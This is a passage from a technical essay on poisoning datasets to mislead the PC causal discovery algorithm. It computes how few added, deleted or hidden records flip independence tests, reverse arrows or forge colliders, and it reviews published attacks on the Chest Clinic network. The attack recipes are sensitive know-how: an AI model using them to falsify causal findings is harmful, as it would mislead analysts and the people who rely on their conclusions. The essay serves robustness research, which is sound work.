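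Conditioning can greatly reduce the number of records an attacker needs. Suppose a variable S explains 75% of the variance of both X and Y, and X and Y are independent given S. The part of X that S leaves unexplained has a standard deviation of only 0.5, and the same holds for Y. If a record has an average S but X and Y three standard deviations above their means, both values are six of these smaller standard deviations from what S predicts, so the record adds 36 to the sums instead of 9. With 10,000 records, six like this are enough to create a dependence given S.

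### The price of hiding a real one

To hide a positive correlation, the attacker plants records at (c, −c), each of which subtracts c² from the sum of products and adds c² to both sums of squares. If 10,000 honest records have a correlation of 0.1, the sum of products starts at 1,000. After the attacker adds 88 records at (3, −3), it is 208, and the correlation is 208/10,792 = 0.0193, just below the threshold. Hiding this correlation takes nearly four times as many records as creating a detectable one from zero, because 0.1 is about four times as far from the threshold as zero is.

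In a small sample, one record can flip a test. The simulation in *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes* (2024) started with 200 records whose correlation was 0.231. Adding one record at (−5, 5) lowered it to 0.100, and adding one at (5, 5) instead raised it to 0.312. The formula predicts 0.094 and 0.316. The threshold for 201 records is about 0.14, so the record at (−5, 5) would make PC delete a real edge. The correlation computed from ranks stayed between 0.204 and 0.233 wherever the extra record went.

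### What it is worth to see the data

So far the honest correlation has been exactly 0 or 0.1, but in a real sample it varies by chance. For Gaussian data, the variance of a sample correlation is about (1 − ρ²)²/n, where ρ is the true correlation. *Robust Estimation of Realized Correlation* (2023) restates this standard result. With 10,000 records, the standard deviation is therefore about 0.01, half the distance from zero to the threshold.

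An attacker who can't see the data and plants 23 records succeeds 53% of the time, because chance helps about as often as it hurts. Raising the success rate to 95% takes 41 records. Similarly, hiding a true correlation of 0.1 works about half the time with 88 records and 97% of the time with 111.

An attacker who sees the data can adjust the number of planted records to the sample. If the correlation among the honest records is 0.01, 11 records at (3, 3) are enough. If it is −0.01, the attacker can plant the 11 records at (3, −3) instead, because the test rejects independence for a strong correlation of either sign. If either sign will do, this attacker never needs more than 23 records.

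An attacker who sees the data can also choose which honest records to remove. The best records to drop to create a positive correlation are those with a high value on one variable and a low value on the other. If X and Y are independent Gaussian variables with a sample correlation of zero, dropping about 40 of 10,000 records takes the correlation past the threshold. Replacing a record removes an honest one and adds an adversarial one, so about 14 replacements are enough.

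Finding the best records to drop used to be computationally difficult. Trying every set of 10 records out of 100 would take about 200 days at a microsecond per set, according to *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026). Repeatedly dropping the most influential record can also miss the best set, because records that seem to have little effect individually may have a large joint effect.

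Konrad and Kuschnig's method finds the set of k records whose removal most changes a regression slope. For fixed inputs, the change is a sum over the dropped records divided by the variation in X that remains. The method starts with an estimate of this ratio, uses it to score every record, recomputes the ratio for the k highest-scoring records, and repeats until the set stops changing. The answer is exact, and each round takes time proportional to n. After the effect of Z is removed from both X and Y, the slope of Y on X is zero exactly when their partial correlation is zero, so the method also suits an attack on a conditional test.

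*An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) uses a faster approximation to find such records in published economics studies. One study is a randomised trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The original analysis found no detectable effect of access to credit on business profits, with an estimate of −4.55 dollars per fortnight and a standard error of 5.88. Removing one household turned the estimate positive, and removing 15 gave a statistically significant estimate of 7.03 with a standard error of 2.55. Nobody had tampered with this trial, but an adversary could have produced the same result by deleting those 15 households, or 0.09% of the records.

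In the calculation for independent variables, flipping the test took 14 replacements, 23 insertions or 40 deletions. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, proved that these three kinds of change give an adversary similar power in a more general sense. They studied tests that decide which of two fully known distributions produced the data, and asked how many records the best possible test needs when an adversary controls a given share of them. Up to a constant factor, the test needs no more records against an adversary who can change records arbitrarily than against one who can only add records but controls twice the share. The same is true if the second adversary can only delete records and controls slightly more than twice the share.

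In the same sense, seeing the data helps the adversary no more than controlling a slightly larger share of the records would. The theorem ignores constant factors in the number of records, so it is consistent with the gap between 23 and 41 records. When the adversary controls a fixed share of a large sample, chance variation is small compared with the shift that the planted records cause, so seeing the data helps little. With a few dozen planted records in 10,000, the variation and the shift are about the same size.

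### Rare traits

With categorical data, the attack needs the fewest added records when the categories are rare. Take two independent yes-or-no traits, each present in 100 of 10,000 cases. Independence predicts that 100 × 100 / 10,000 = 1 case has both traits, and suppose exactly one does. If the attacker adds three cases with both traits, the table contains 4 such cases, while the number expected under independence is 1.06. The chi-squared statistic is then 8.3, above the threshold of 3.84. With two added cases it is 3.77, just below the threshold.

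Fisher's exact test also rejects independence for the table with three added cases, with a p-value of about 0.02. Analysts usually recommend it when expected counts are this small, because the chi-squared approximation is then poor and the exact test calculates the probability of each possible table directly. The p-value correctly reflects how seldom four shared cases would arise by chance, but the test can't detect that someone invented three of them.

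A few extra records in a rare cell can change the chi-squared statistic a lot because it divides each squared gap between observed and expected counts by the expected count. Without tampering, a count with an expected value of 1 varies by about 1 from sample to sample, so three extra cases are a large departure. A count with an expected value of 2,500 varies by dozens, so three more would barely matter. The same effect appears in the correlation formula. If a share p of the cases has a trait, a "yes" lies √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the mean, which is 9.95 for a trait with a frequency of 1%. A case with two such traits therefore affects the correlation as much as a measurement about ten standard deviations above the mean on both variables, although the record doesn't look extreme.

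The table shows how many added yes/yes cases make the test reject independence at the 5% level in a dataset of 10,000 cases, when the honest counts match independence exactly.

| Frequency of each trait | Expected cases with both | Distance of a "yes" from the mean, in standard deviations | Added cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,500 | 1 | 202 |
| 10% | 100 | 3 | 23 |
| 5% | 25 | 4.4 | 11 |
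| 1% | 1 | 9.95 | 3 |

An attacker who can't see the data needs only slightly more records. When each trait occurs in 1% of records, the honest data often have 0 shared cases instead of 1, and adding three then falls just short of the threshold. Adding a fourth guarantees success as long as each trait has 100 honest cases.

Hiding a dependence between rare traits takes far fewer deletions than insertions. Suppose 10 cases have both traits where independence predicts 1. Adding a case with only one of the traits lowers the correlation only slightly, so the attacker would have to add about 275 such cases, split evenly between the two traits. Deleting 8 of the 10 shared cases has the same effect. An adversary who can only hide values could do this by blanking out one trait in each of those 8 cases, provided that the analyst drops incomplete records.

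Conditioning on categorical variables leaves fewer records in each cell, so a single added record can be enough to flip the test. With five yes-or-no variables in the conditioning set, the test adds up the statistics of 32 separate tables. Under independence the total averages 32, and the threshold is 46.2. If one table contains 100 records, of which one has only trait X, another has only trait Y, and the rest have neither, adding a single record with both traits raises that table's contribution from about 0 to 24. This would raise an average total to about 56, well past the threshold. An attacker who knows the data can look for such a table.

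### Why more data do not help

More data is the usual remedy for sampling error, but it doesn't remove this weakness. Setting the planted correlation kc²/(n + kc²) equal to the threshold 1.96/√n gives, for large n,

k ≈ 1.96 √n / c²

The number of records needed to create a dependence therefore grows like √n, and their share of the data shrinks like 1/√n. Hiding a true correlation ρ takes about ρn/c² records when n is large, which is a fixed share of the data. The table shows both numbers at c = 3 for samples whose correlation before the attack equals the true one.

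| Honest records | Records to create a dependence | Share | Records to hide a correlation of 0.1 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.8% | 4 | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 23 | 0.23% | 88 | 0.88% |
| 100,000 | 70 | 0.07% | about 1,040 | 1.04% |
| 1,000,000 | 219 | 0.02% | about 10,900 | 1.09% |

Many adversaries control a share of the data rather than a fixed number of records. One of twenty hospitals may be dishonest, or bots may submit a fixed percentage of survey responses, so the number of bad records grows with the sample. Suppose the adversary adds one planted record at c = 3 for every 400 honest ones. The planted correlation is then 0.0225/1.0225 = 0.022 at every sample size. The threshold falls as 1.96/√n and drops below 0.022 once n passes about 8,000, so the attack usually succeeds above that size and usually fails below it. With a million records, Fisher's statistic is about 22,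 and the test would falsely reject independence at any customary significance level.

As the sample grows, an adversary needs a larger share of the records to hide a real dependence. Hiding a correlation of 0.1 takes 0.4% of the records in a sample of 1,000, and the share levels off at about 1.1% in very large samples. The share needed to overturn a finding of independence instead falls toward zero, and PC relies on those findings to delete edges and orient colliders.

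Broderick and colleagues proved a similar result for deletion that covers a much wider class of estimators, including ordinary regression. They show that the largest change from dropping a given share of the data is the noise in the estimate, measured so that it does not shrink with the sample size, multiplied by a factor that depends mainly on the share dropped. This factor is about 0.027 for a share of 1% if the influences of the individual records follow a normal distribution. A nonsignificant estimate has to move by at most 1.96/√n times the noise to become significant, so if it starts at zero, dropping 1% is enough once n passes about 5,400. For any fixed share, however small, an adversary can overturn a finding of no significant effect once the sample is large enough, even if the model is correct and the data contain no outliers.

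More data help against an adversary who can insert only a fixed number of records. Going from 10,000 honest records to 40,000 raises the number of inserted records needed to create a false dependence from 23 to 44, so an attacker with 30 records would usually fail in the larger sample. But the analyst has to quadruple the sample to roughly double the number the attacker needs.

Corrupted records also limit precision in problems other than estimating correlations. For estimating the centre of a normal distribution, Xie, Gao and Lafferty (2025) report in *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* that the best possible confidence interval has a length of order 1/√n + ε, where n is the sample size and ε is the corrupted share, so a larger sample can't shrink it below order ε. The analyst has to know ε to build this interval, and in general can't learn it from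 the data, because nothing marks which records are corrupt. Without knowing ε, the best interval is far longer and shrinks only with the logarithm of n.

Xie and colleagues also found that more data do help when the adversary corrupts only the noise in a regression's outcome, independently of the predictors. Their interval then keeps shrinking in proportion to 1/√n, and they don't need to know ε to compute it. This is roughly the case of an adversary who can alter one column but can't match the changes to the other columns. The attacks above depend on planting two values in the same record, or on looking at both values to choose which records to drop.

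## How one wrong answer spreads through the graph

The counts so far measure the effort needed to flip one test. PC runs many tests and combines the results by fixed rules, so the effect on the graph depends on which test flips and when PC runs it. Some flips remove a single edge, while others reverse arrows between variables whose own tests all came out right.

The record counts are again calculated for idealised data, here using Fisher's test at the 5% level and 10,000 genuine Gaussian records whose sample correlations equal the true ones. Half of the planted records have all their signs reversed.

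### One acceptance against many rejections

A single accepted independence deletes an edge, so an edge survives only if every test on it rejects independence. *Estimating and Controlling the False Discovery Rate of the PC Algorithm* (Strobl, Spirtes and Visweswaran, 2016) therefore uses the largest p-value among an edge's tests, which is the weakest evidence of dependence, as the p-value for the whole edge. This method limits the share of false edges in the skeleton provided that no test misses a real dependence, but an attacker who wants to delete an edge tries to cause such a miss.

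PC deletes an edge if any one test finds independence, so an attacker who wants to delete a true edge can choose the test that needs the fewest records to give the wrong answer. For example, take a chain X → Y → Z with a correlation of 0.3 along each arrow. Hiding the dependence of Y and Z in the unconditional test takes 306 records with Y = 3 and Z = −3. Hiding it in the test given X takes 278, because X accounts for a little of the correlation. The attacker has more tests to choose from when the pair has more neighbours. If each member of a pair has five other neighbours and they share none, PC can run up to 63 tests on the pair.

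To add the edge X – Z to the chain, an attacker has to change the result of only the test given Y, because the unconditional test easily detects the correlation of 0.09 between X and Z. Planting 21 records with X = 3, Y = 0 and Z = 3 raises the statistic given Y from 0 to 2.04. PC then keeps the edge X – Z and returns a triangle of undirected edges, so a reader can't tell from the graph that X affects Z only through Y.

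Other false edges may require the attacker to win several tests, but that needn't take many more planted records than winning one, since the same records count in all of them. In some cases the laws of probability even settle the later tests in the attacker's favour. Faller and Janzing (2025), in *On Different Notions of Redundancy in Conditional-Independence-Based Discovery of Graphical Models*, give the example of a graph that contains only X → Y and an unrelated variable Z. Suppose a test wrongly finds that Y and Z are dependent. If Y and Z are dependent and X and Z are not, then Y and Z are dependent given X in every probability distribution, so a test of Y and Z given X will probably repeat the error. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.6, for example, 23 planted records with X = 0, Y = 3 and Z = 3 give a statistic of 2.03 overall and 2.5 given X.

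In the PC algorithm, later evidence can't overturn an edge deletion or a stored separating set. In *Causal Discovery as Dialectical Aggregation*, Wei, Chen and Liao (2026) therefore propose weighing the test results against each other.

### Reversing an arrow without attacking it

On honest data from the chain X → Y → Z, PC returns X – Y – Z, which leaves both directions open. Suppose that an attacker plants 77 records with X = 3, Y = 0 and Z = −3. PC then goes through these steps:

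1. It tests the three pairs without conditioning. The correlation of X and Z has fallen from 0.09 to 0.0194, just below the threshold, so PC deletes the line X – Z and stores the empty set as the pair's separating set.
2. It tests X and Y given Z, and Y and Z given X. Both tests find strong dependence, so both lines stay. PC doesn't test X and Z given Y, because that line has already gone.
3. It looks at the triple X – Y – Z, whose outer variables have no line between them. Y is not in their stored separating set, so PC returns X → Y ← Z.

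| Pair | Conditioning set | Statistic, honest data | Statistic, 77 planted records | Result with planted records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y | none | 30.9 | 30.0 | dependent |
| Y, Z | none | 30.9 | 30.0 | dependent |
| X, Z | none | 9.0 | 1.94 | independent, delete line, store the empty set |
| X, Y | Z | 29.6 | 30.8 | dependent |
| Y, Z | X | 29.6 | 30.8 | dependent |
| X, Z | Y | 0.0 | 7.1 | dependent, but PC never runs this test |

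The skeleton is correct, because X and Z share no edge in the true graph. On honest data, PC would have deleted the line between them one round later, with Y as the separating set. The attack changed only the separating set, from Y to the empty set, but this reverses the arrow Y → Z, even though the test statistics for Y and Z stay at about 30. An analyst would conclude that changing Y has no effect on Z. Reversing the arrow takes far fewer records than the 278 needed to delete it, because the attacker only has to hide the weak indirect dependence between X and Z.

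The same mistake can happen without an adversary. *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference* (Ramsey, Zhang and Spirtes, 2012; first published in 2006) shows that PC makes it even with perfect tests if a failure of faithfulness leaves the outer variables of a triple independent. Small samples produce it too. *How PC-based Methods Err* (Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) uses a chain from X to Z in which each variable passes on 0.2 of its value, so that X and Z have a correlation of about 0.039. With 1,000 records, the overall test misses this dependence about 76% of the time. PC then returns a false collider, and nothing in its results reveals the error.

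Ramsey, Zhang and Spirtes's conservative PC offers some protection in such cases. For each triple, it tests the outer pair for independence given every subset of their neighbours, and it adds arrowheads only if the middle variable is in none of the sets that separate the pair. If the middle variable is in some but not all of these sets, the algorithm marks the triple as ambiguous. In the honest small sample, X and Z usually test as independent both overall and given Y, so conservative PC would leave the triple unoriented.

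A check of the output graph against the test results would not detect the 77 planted records. Among records with the same Y, they make X and Z negatively related, with a statistic of 7.1, as a true collider with two positive arrows would. Only the empty set therefore separates X and Z, and all six possible tests among the three variables agree with X → Y ← Z. Faltenbacher and colleagues prove that no check based only on the test results and the output graph can expose an error if some distribution fits all the results and is faithful to that graph, and the attacker's dataset meets this condition.

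### How far an arrowhead travels

A false collider can lead PC's orientation rules to misdirect edges well beyond its own triple. In another example from Faller and Janzing, a chain of causes runs from X_k down to X₁, and X₁ has two effects, X₀ and Z. A single test wrongly indicates that X₀ and Z are independent, so PC orients the last part of the graph as X₀ → X₁ ← Z. Since no edge joins X₀ and X₂, PC must then point the edge X₁ – X₂ away from X₁ to avoid forming another collider. The same rule applies to X₂ – X₃ and so on up the chain, until all k + 1 arrows point the wrong way. If each arrow has a correlation of 0.3, the attack takes 77 records however long the chain is.

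A false arrowhead stops spreading at a triangle, because the rule applies only where the outer variables have no edge between them. Trees contain no triangles, so a false arrowhead can spread furthest in them, although Uhler and colleagues found that trees violate strong faithfulness less often than denser graphs.

Errors spread less in some algorithms. *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) uses likelihood ratio tests to orient edges, starting with pairs that share no neighbours to limit the spread of errors. In its experiments, correcting the first wrong arrow changed the final graph little. In one case, it gave one more correct arrow and one fewer reversed arrow. However, these errors arose without an attacker, who could target an arrow on which many others depend.

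Attackers can also set the direction of an edge that honest data would leave undirected. When the 23 records join the unrelated variable Z to Y, PC finds X – Y and Y – Z and deletes X – Z with an empty separating set, so it returns X → Y ← Z. If the true arrow is Y → X, the attack has reversed it. Joining Z to X instead would have produced Y → X. Conservative PC would mark the triple as ambiguous, because X and Z also test as independent given Y, with a statistic of 1.5. With 31 records, that statistic passes 1.96, and conservative PC also returns X → Y ← Z.

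A false edge can also erase correct arrows. If the true graph is X → Y ← Z, and X and Z each have a correlation of 0.3 with Y, then 23 records with X = 3, Y = 0 and Z = −3 make X and Z appear dependent in every test. PC therefore keeps the edge X – Z, which turns the triple into a triangle, so both arrowheads disappear, along with any others that PC would have derived from them.

A false collider sometimes contradicts another collider. If PC finds colliders at both Y and Z in X – Y – Z – W, the edge between Y and Z needs an arrowhead at each end, which no acyclic graph allows. In the software that Colombo and Maathuis describe, the collider that PC processes last overwrites the other. Ramsey (2016), in *Improving Accuracy and Scalability of the PC Algorithm by Maximizing P-value*, proposes orienting the colliders with the highest p-values first and refusing any that conflict with them. An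 attacker can exploit this rule too. In the worked example, planting 100 records instead of 77 brings the correlation of X and Z to exactly zero and the p-value to 1. The p-values of true independences are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the forged collider would take precedence over almost any genuine one.

### Tests that never run

When PC deletes an edge, it also removes each variable from the other's list of neighbours, which limits the conditioning sets it can try later. Colombo and Maathuis give an example with five variables in which X₃ and X₄ share a true edge, while X₂ and X₄ share none and are independent only given X₁ and X₃ together. Suppose a test wrongly finds X₃ and X₄ independent given X₁ and X₅. If PC reaches this pair before X₂ and X₄, it removes X₃ from X₄'s list. PC has already correctly separated X₁ and X₂, so X₁ is not on X₂'s list. Neither X₂'s list nor X₄'s now contains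 both X₁ and X₃, so PC never runs the test that would separate X₂ from X₄. One false acceptance has removed a true edge and left a false one in the graph, and the attacker did not have to corrupt any test of X₂ and X₄. *A Fast PC Algorithm with Reversed-order Pruning and A Parallelization Strategy* (2021) describes the general pattern, in which errors at early stages cause more errors at later ones.

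If PC reaches X₂ and X₄ first, it separates them correctly and makes only one error. The output can therefore depend on the order of the variables, which anyone who supplies the data file can usually choose without changing any values. Colombo and Maathuis measured this effect by running PC with 26 variable orderings on the activity of 5,361 genes in 63 yeast cultures. The resulting skeletons had 5,015 to 5,159 edges. About 1,500 edges appeared in every run, but about 2,000 appeared in half of the runs or fewer.

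PC-stable, a modified version of PC, updates the neighbour lists only at the end of each round, so the skeleton no longer depends on the order of the variables. On the yeast data, PC-stable found 2,086 edges, including all 1,478 that PC had found in every ordering. In simulations with 1,000 variables and 50 records, it ran about 801,000 tests on average, compared with 662,000 for PC, and made fewer errors in the skeleton at every significance level. With 50 variables and 1,000 records, the two skeletons were about equally accurate.

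PC-stable removes the effect of variable order within a round, but errors still pass from one round to the next. If an attacker makes X₃ and X₄ test as independent in the first round, PC-stable drops X₃ from X₄'s list of neighbors before the next round begins. It then keeps the false edge between X₂ and X₄ regardless of variable order.

The stored separating sets can still depend on the order of the tests. In a dataset of 392 cars, Faltenbacher and colleagues found that fuel economy and engine displacement were independent given weight together with any one of acceleration, horsepower or number of cylinders. Whether PC treats horsepower as a collider depends on which of these sets it tries first. Conservative PC and a majority-vote variant by Colombo and Maathuis avoid this by considering all the sets. Both become very cautious, however, and on the yeast data they gave a direction to only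 about 90 of the 2,086 edges.

### Would fewer tests help?

If every test is a target, an algorithm that needs fewer tests might seem safer. Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery*, worked out how far the number can fall. In the worst case, the number of tests PC runs grows exponentially with the largest number of neighbours of any variable. With their algorithm, Greedy Ancestral Search (GAS), it grows exponentially with the size of the largest group of variables that are all joined to each other by undirected edges in the CPDAG. On a six-variable dataset of wing noise, GAS ran 46 distinct tests and PC ran 104.

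The saving comes from learning which variables come earlier in the causal order. An analyst who knew the whole order would need only one test per pair, conditioning on the other variables that precede the later one. For the chain X → Y → Z, the tests would be X and Y unconditionally, X and Z given Y, and Y and Z given X. The 77 planted records could then no longer reverse Y → Z, because the order fixes its direction. They would instead add a false edge X → Z, since the test statistic for X and Z given Y is 7.1. The 21 records described earlier would still be enough to add this edge, and deleting Y → Z would still take 278.

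Without a known order, GAS has to infer one from the tests, which gives attackers another target. If two variables are independent but become dependent given a third, GAS treats the third as a collider or a descendant of one and places it later in the order. An attacker can therefore move a variable by creating a conditional dependence, and the number of records this takes grows only with √n. The inference can also fail without an attacker, as it did on the wing data. The experimenters had set the angle of the wing, so it could not be an effect of the other variables. But sound frequency and wing width were independent overall and dependent given the angle, so GAS placed the angle among the effects. PC did not make this mistake. Franquesa Monés and colleagues note that the test results may be correct and that unrecorded common causes may explain the error.

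Running fewer tests also leaves fewer results that could contradict a forged one. PC-stable ran more tests than PC and made fewer errors, and GAS+, which adds some tests to GAS, performed better than GAS in practice. But GAS was more accurate than PC on dense simulated graphs and less accurate on sparse ones, so the number of tests doesn't determine accuracy by itself. PC uses an additional test mainly as another chance to delete an edge, and doesn't check the finished graph against its test results. Faller and Janzing describe a case in which PC's output implies that two variables are independent, although its first round of tests found them dependent.

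In some graphs, no additional test could expose a forged result. Franquesa Monés and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs at least 2^s − s − 1 tests to confirm the equivalence class, where s is the size of the largest group of variables that are all joined by undirected edges in the graph representing that class. If s is 10, that is 1,013 tests. An algorithm that never conditions on some subset of the group can't rule out a graph that lacks one of the edges. In a graph where every pair shares an edge, a single test separates the true graph from one without a given edge, so if an attacker flips that test's result, no other result will contradict it.

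None of these comparisons used tampered data. Ordinary sampling errors may well give contradictory results, but an attacker can choose records that give consistent ones. In the worked example, the 77 records hid the overall dependence between X and Z and created the dependence given Y that the false graph predicts.

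## Attacks that have been tried

Few researchers have tested attacks on causal discovery algorithms, and most of their experiments are small. PC was the first target. In 2018, Alsuwat, Alsuwat and colleagues began adding forged cases to simulated data or altering existing ones. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in the Context of Bayesian Networks* (2019), they found that a few contaminated cases were enough to corrupt the graph that PC learns for a small Bayesian network, which is a directed acyclic graph with a table of probabilities for each variable given its parents. A second team later tried to mislead causal discovery by hiding true values.

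### Forged patients in a chest clinic

The South Carolina group used the Chest Clinic network, a fictitious example devised by Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter. It has eight yes-or-no variables and eight arrows. A recent visit to Asia raises the risk of tuberculosis, and smoking raises the risks of lung cancer and bronchitis. A combined variable is "yes" if the patient has tuberculosis or lung cancer. It affects the chest X-ray and shortness of breath, and bronchitis also causes shortness of breath.

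In 2018 the group simulated 10,000 patients with the commercial package Hugin and ran its version of PC on them at the 5% significance level. Even without an attack, the learned graph was not in the same equivalence class as the true one. It had arrows from dyspnoea to bronchitis and from bronchitis to smoking, both the wrong way round. The group still used this graph as its baseline and counted an attack as successful if it changed the graph in the intended way.

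Sampling error may not be the only reason for the poor baseline. Tuberculosis and lung cancer together determine the combined variable, so once they are fixed, it is independent of everything else, including the X-ray that it influences. This independence does not come from a d-separation, so faithfulness fails. PC would delete the true edge between the combined variable and the X-ray even with unlimited data and perfect tests.

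The group defined a measure of link strength to choose which edges to attack. Each combination of values of an edge's two variables, such as "visited Asia, has tuberculosis", has its own probability distribution. If y of n relevant patients show the combination, a Beta(y + a, n − y + b) distribution describes the plausible values of the underlying probability, where a and b represent the analyst's prior beliefs. More patients make the distribution narrower and its peak higher. The strength of the link is the lowest height, across all combinations, of the density at its mean, (y + a)/(n + a + b).

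The measure therefore mostly reflects how many patients inform the estimate. Under the network's usual probabilities, about 100 of 10,000 patients visited Asia and five of those have tuberculosis. With a = b = 1, this gives a peak about 17 high. About 500 of the roughly 5,000 smokers have lung cancer, which gives a peak of about 94. Neither height measures the margin of a test, which depends on how strongly the two variables are related as well as on the number of patients.

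The group used low values to find edges that would be easy to remove and high values to find false edges that would look believable. The table shows how many patients the group had to add or alter, and the results of the 2019 repetition on 20,000 simulated patients.

| Change to the learned graph | 10,000 patients | 20,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Add smoking – dyspnoea | 74 added | 67 added |
| Add smoking – combined variable | 40 added | 21 added |
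| Add bronchitis – lung cancer | 13 added | 7 added |
| Add tuberculosis – lung cancer | 8 added | 4 added |
| Add visit to Asia – combined variable | 3 added | 7 added |
| Remove visit to Asia – tuberculosis | 3 altered | 3 altered |

Tuberculosis and lung cancer are the two parents of a collider, the combined variable, so the edge between them hides the collider from PC. The group reported that PC behaved unstably when they added 17 forged patients instead of 8.

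The link-strength measure correctly identified the edge between visiting Asia and tuberculosis as the weakest. A calculation with the usual probabilities shows why changing three patients was enough. If the two variables were independent, about one patient in 10,000 would have both traits, but the simulated clinic should have about five, which gives a chi-squared statistic of about 15. If an attacker changes two of the five to "no" on both variables, the statistic falls to 4.1, still above the threshold of 3.84. Changing a third lowers it to 1.1.

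The measure was less useful for adding edges. The group ranked five candidates, with the edge between bronchitis and lung cancer as the most believable. Adding that edge took 13 forged patients, but adding another candidate, the edge between tuberculosis and lung cancer, took only 8.

### Why one edge cost 74 patients or 1,701

The group also tested how much the choice of forged patient matters. It added the edge between smoking and dyspnoea in four ways, each time using patients with a single combination of the two values. Adding the edge took the fewest patients, 74, when they were smokers with dyspnoea, and the most, 1,701, when they were non-smokers without dyspnoea. Two of the four versions exceeded the group's limit of 500 forged patients, or 5% of the data.

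By the group's rule, a combination needs fewer forged patients if its cell contributes more to the chi-squared statistic in the table of smoking against dyspnoea. This does not fully explain the results. Half of the patients in the network smoke, so the two cells with dyspnoea should each contribute about 156, but one combination needed 74 forged patients and the other 272.

The conditional tests give a better explanation. Smoking and dyspnoea are strongly related overall because smokers are more likely to have bronchitis, so PC can delete the edge only when it holds fixed both bronchitis and the other route, which runs through lung cancer. The attacker therefore has to change the results of those tests. The table gives the expected counts among the roughly 5,200 patients who do not have bronchitis, tuberculosis or lung cancer.

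| Forged patients | Number needed | Expected honest patients with the same two values |
|---|---|---|
| Smoker with dyspnoea | 74 | 178 |
| Non-smoker with dyspnoea | 272 | 343 |
| Smoker without dyspnoea | 1,120 | 1,603 |
| Non-smoker without dyspnoea | 1,701 | 3,086 |

The attack needed fewer forged patients when the combination was rarer. In this part of the data, one more smoker with dyspnoea raises that cell's actual count by 1 and its expected count by about 0.4, so the gap grows by about 0.6. One more non-smoker without dyspnoea widens the gap by only 0.03, because that cell's expected count rises by nearly as much as its actual count. The ratio between these two increases is about 17, and in the experiment it was 23.

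This explanation works only if most of the forged patients did not have bronchitis. Among patients with bronchitis, smokers with dyspnoea are the most common combination and non-smokers without dyspnoea the rarest, so the order would be reversed. To attack efficiently, the attacker therefore has to choose the values of the variables that PC conditions on, as well as the two values that define a false edge.

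### A chosen conclusion about smoking

The aim of all these attacks was only to change the graph. The group then tried to produce a specific conclusion, that smoking causes dyspnoea but not lung cancer.

Removing the edge between smoking and lung cancer took 114 altered patients, compared with three for the edge from the visit to Asia. In the network, 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers have lung cancer, so hundreds of patients support the smoking edge, while only about five support the Asia edge. Adding the edge between smoking and dyspnoea then took another 74 forged patients, the same number as before. In total the attacker altered or added 188 patients, equal to 1.9% of the original dataset.

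The attack was meant to add an arrow from smoking to dyspnoea, but the new arrow ran the other way. Hugin's version of PC chooses a random direction for any line that the orientation rules leave undirected, as long as this creates no new collider or cycle. An attacker who wants a particular arrow would therefore also have to forge a collider that fixes its direction, as in the example of the 77 planted records.

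### Twice the data, in five deliveries

If the number of planted records needed to create a dependence grows with √n, doubling the data should have raised each of the first five numbers in the first table by about 40%. Four fell, and the number for the visit to Asia and the combined variable rose. The number needed to remove the weakest edge stayed at three, although the calculation that gave three for 10,000 patients gives six for 20,000.

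The most likely reason is that each number comes from a single simulated dataset. The test statistic on the unaltered data varies by chance from sample to sample, which can halve the number of forged records an attacker needs. The figures are therefore good evidence that a few dozen forged records or fewer can be enough for rare traits, but poor evidence of how the number depends on sample size. Estimating that would take many simulated datasets of each size.

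In the 2019 experiments, the group also spread the attack over time. They treated 12,000 of the 20,000 patients as data the analyst had already checked, and delivered the other 8,000 in four batches of 2,000, with forged patients mixed in. The analyst reran PC after each batch. All six attacks succeeded with the same total number of forged or altered patients as before. This is expected, because the final dataset contained the same 20,000 patients and the same amount of poison.

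Spreading an attack over several batches changed where an analyst would look for the cause. In three of the six attacks, the last batch contained no forged patients, but the graph still changed when it arrived. An analyst who inspected only that batch would have found nothing wrong. On average, however, clean data dilute a planted dependence and strengthen a real one, so these attacks needed a last batch that happened to push a borderline test in the direction the attacker wanted. An attacker who supplies all the batches could arrange this by choosing which honest patients to deliver last. The 2019 paper's main proposal was a detector for both the single and the spread-out attacks.

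In a 2020 journal paper, Alsuwat, Alsuwat and colleagues posed the problem more generally. The attacker starts with a network, a dataset generated from it, and a second network that differs from the first by one missing, reversed or additional edge. The attacker must find the fewest record additions, deletions and substitutions that make PC return the second network. This definition covers all the ways of changing records and includes reversing an edge as a goal, whereas the earlier experiments had added and removed edges.

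*Evaluating the Efficacy of Latent Variables in Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks* (Alzahrani, Alsuwat and Alsuwat, 2024) is mainly about detection, but it considers four of the earlier kinds of attack. These add a collider, hide an existing collider behind a new edge, remove the weakest edge or add the most believable edge. The paper uses PC-stable in R, which extends the work to a second version of the algorithm, but again on the Chest Clinic network.

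The experiments on forged patients used a network of only eight yes-or-no variables. Two of these represent traits that affect about 1% of patients, so several attacks need unusually few forged patients. The simulated data contain none of the measurement errors or missing causes of real records. The group also assumed that the attacker knows the algorithm and the dataset, but it made the poisoned datasets by hand, adding patients to one cell at a time. An attacker who searched systematically over all eight values might need fewer forged patients.

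### Hiding values so that a dependence disappears

Koyuncu and colleagues designed their adversarial missingness attack, which only hides true values, to remove one edge from the learned graph. The attacker starts with a false model that lacks the edge but is otherwise as close as possible to the true one. If the variables are Gaussian and the relationships linear, the attacker can build this model by dropping the unwanted parent, refitting the child on its remaining parents, and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

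The attacker then uses rejection sampling, a standard way of turning draws from one distribution into draws from another by discarding some of them:

1. For each record, take the values of the child and its original parents, and divide their probability under the false model by their probability under the true one.
2. Find the largest ratio, M.
3. Show the record's values for these variables with probability equal to its own ratio divided by M, and hide them otherwise.

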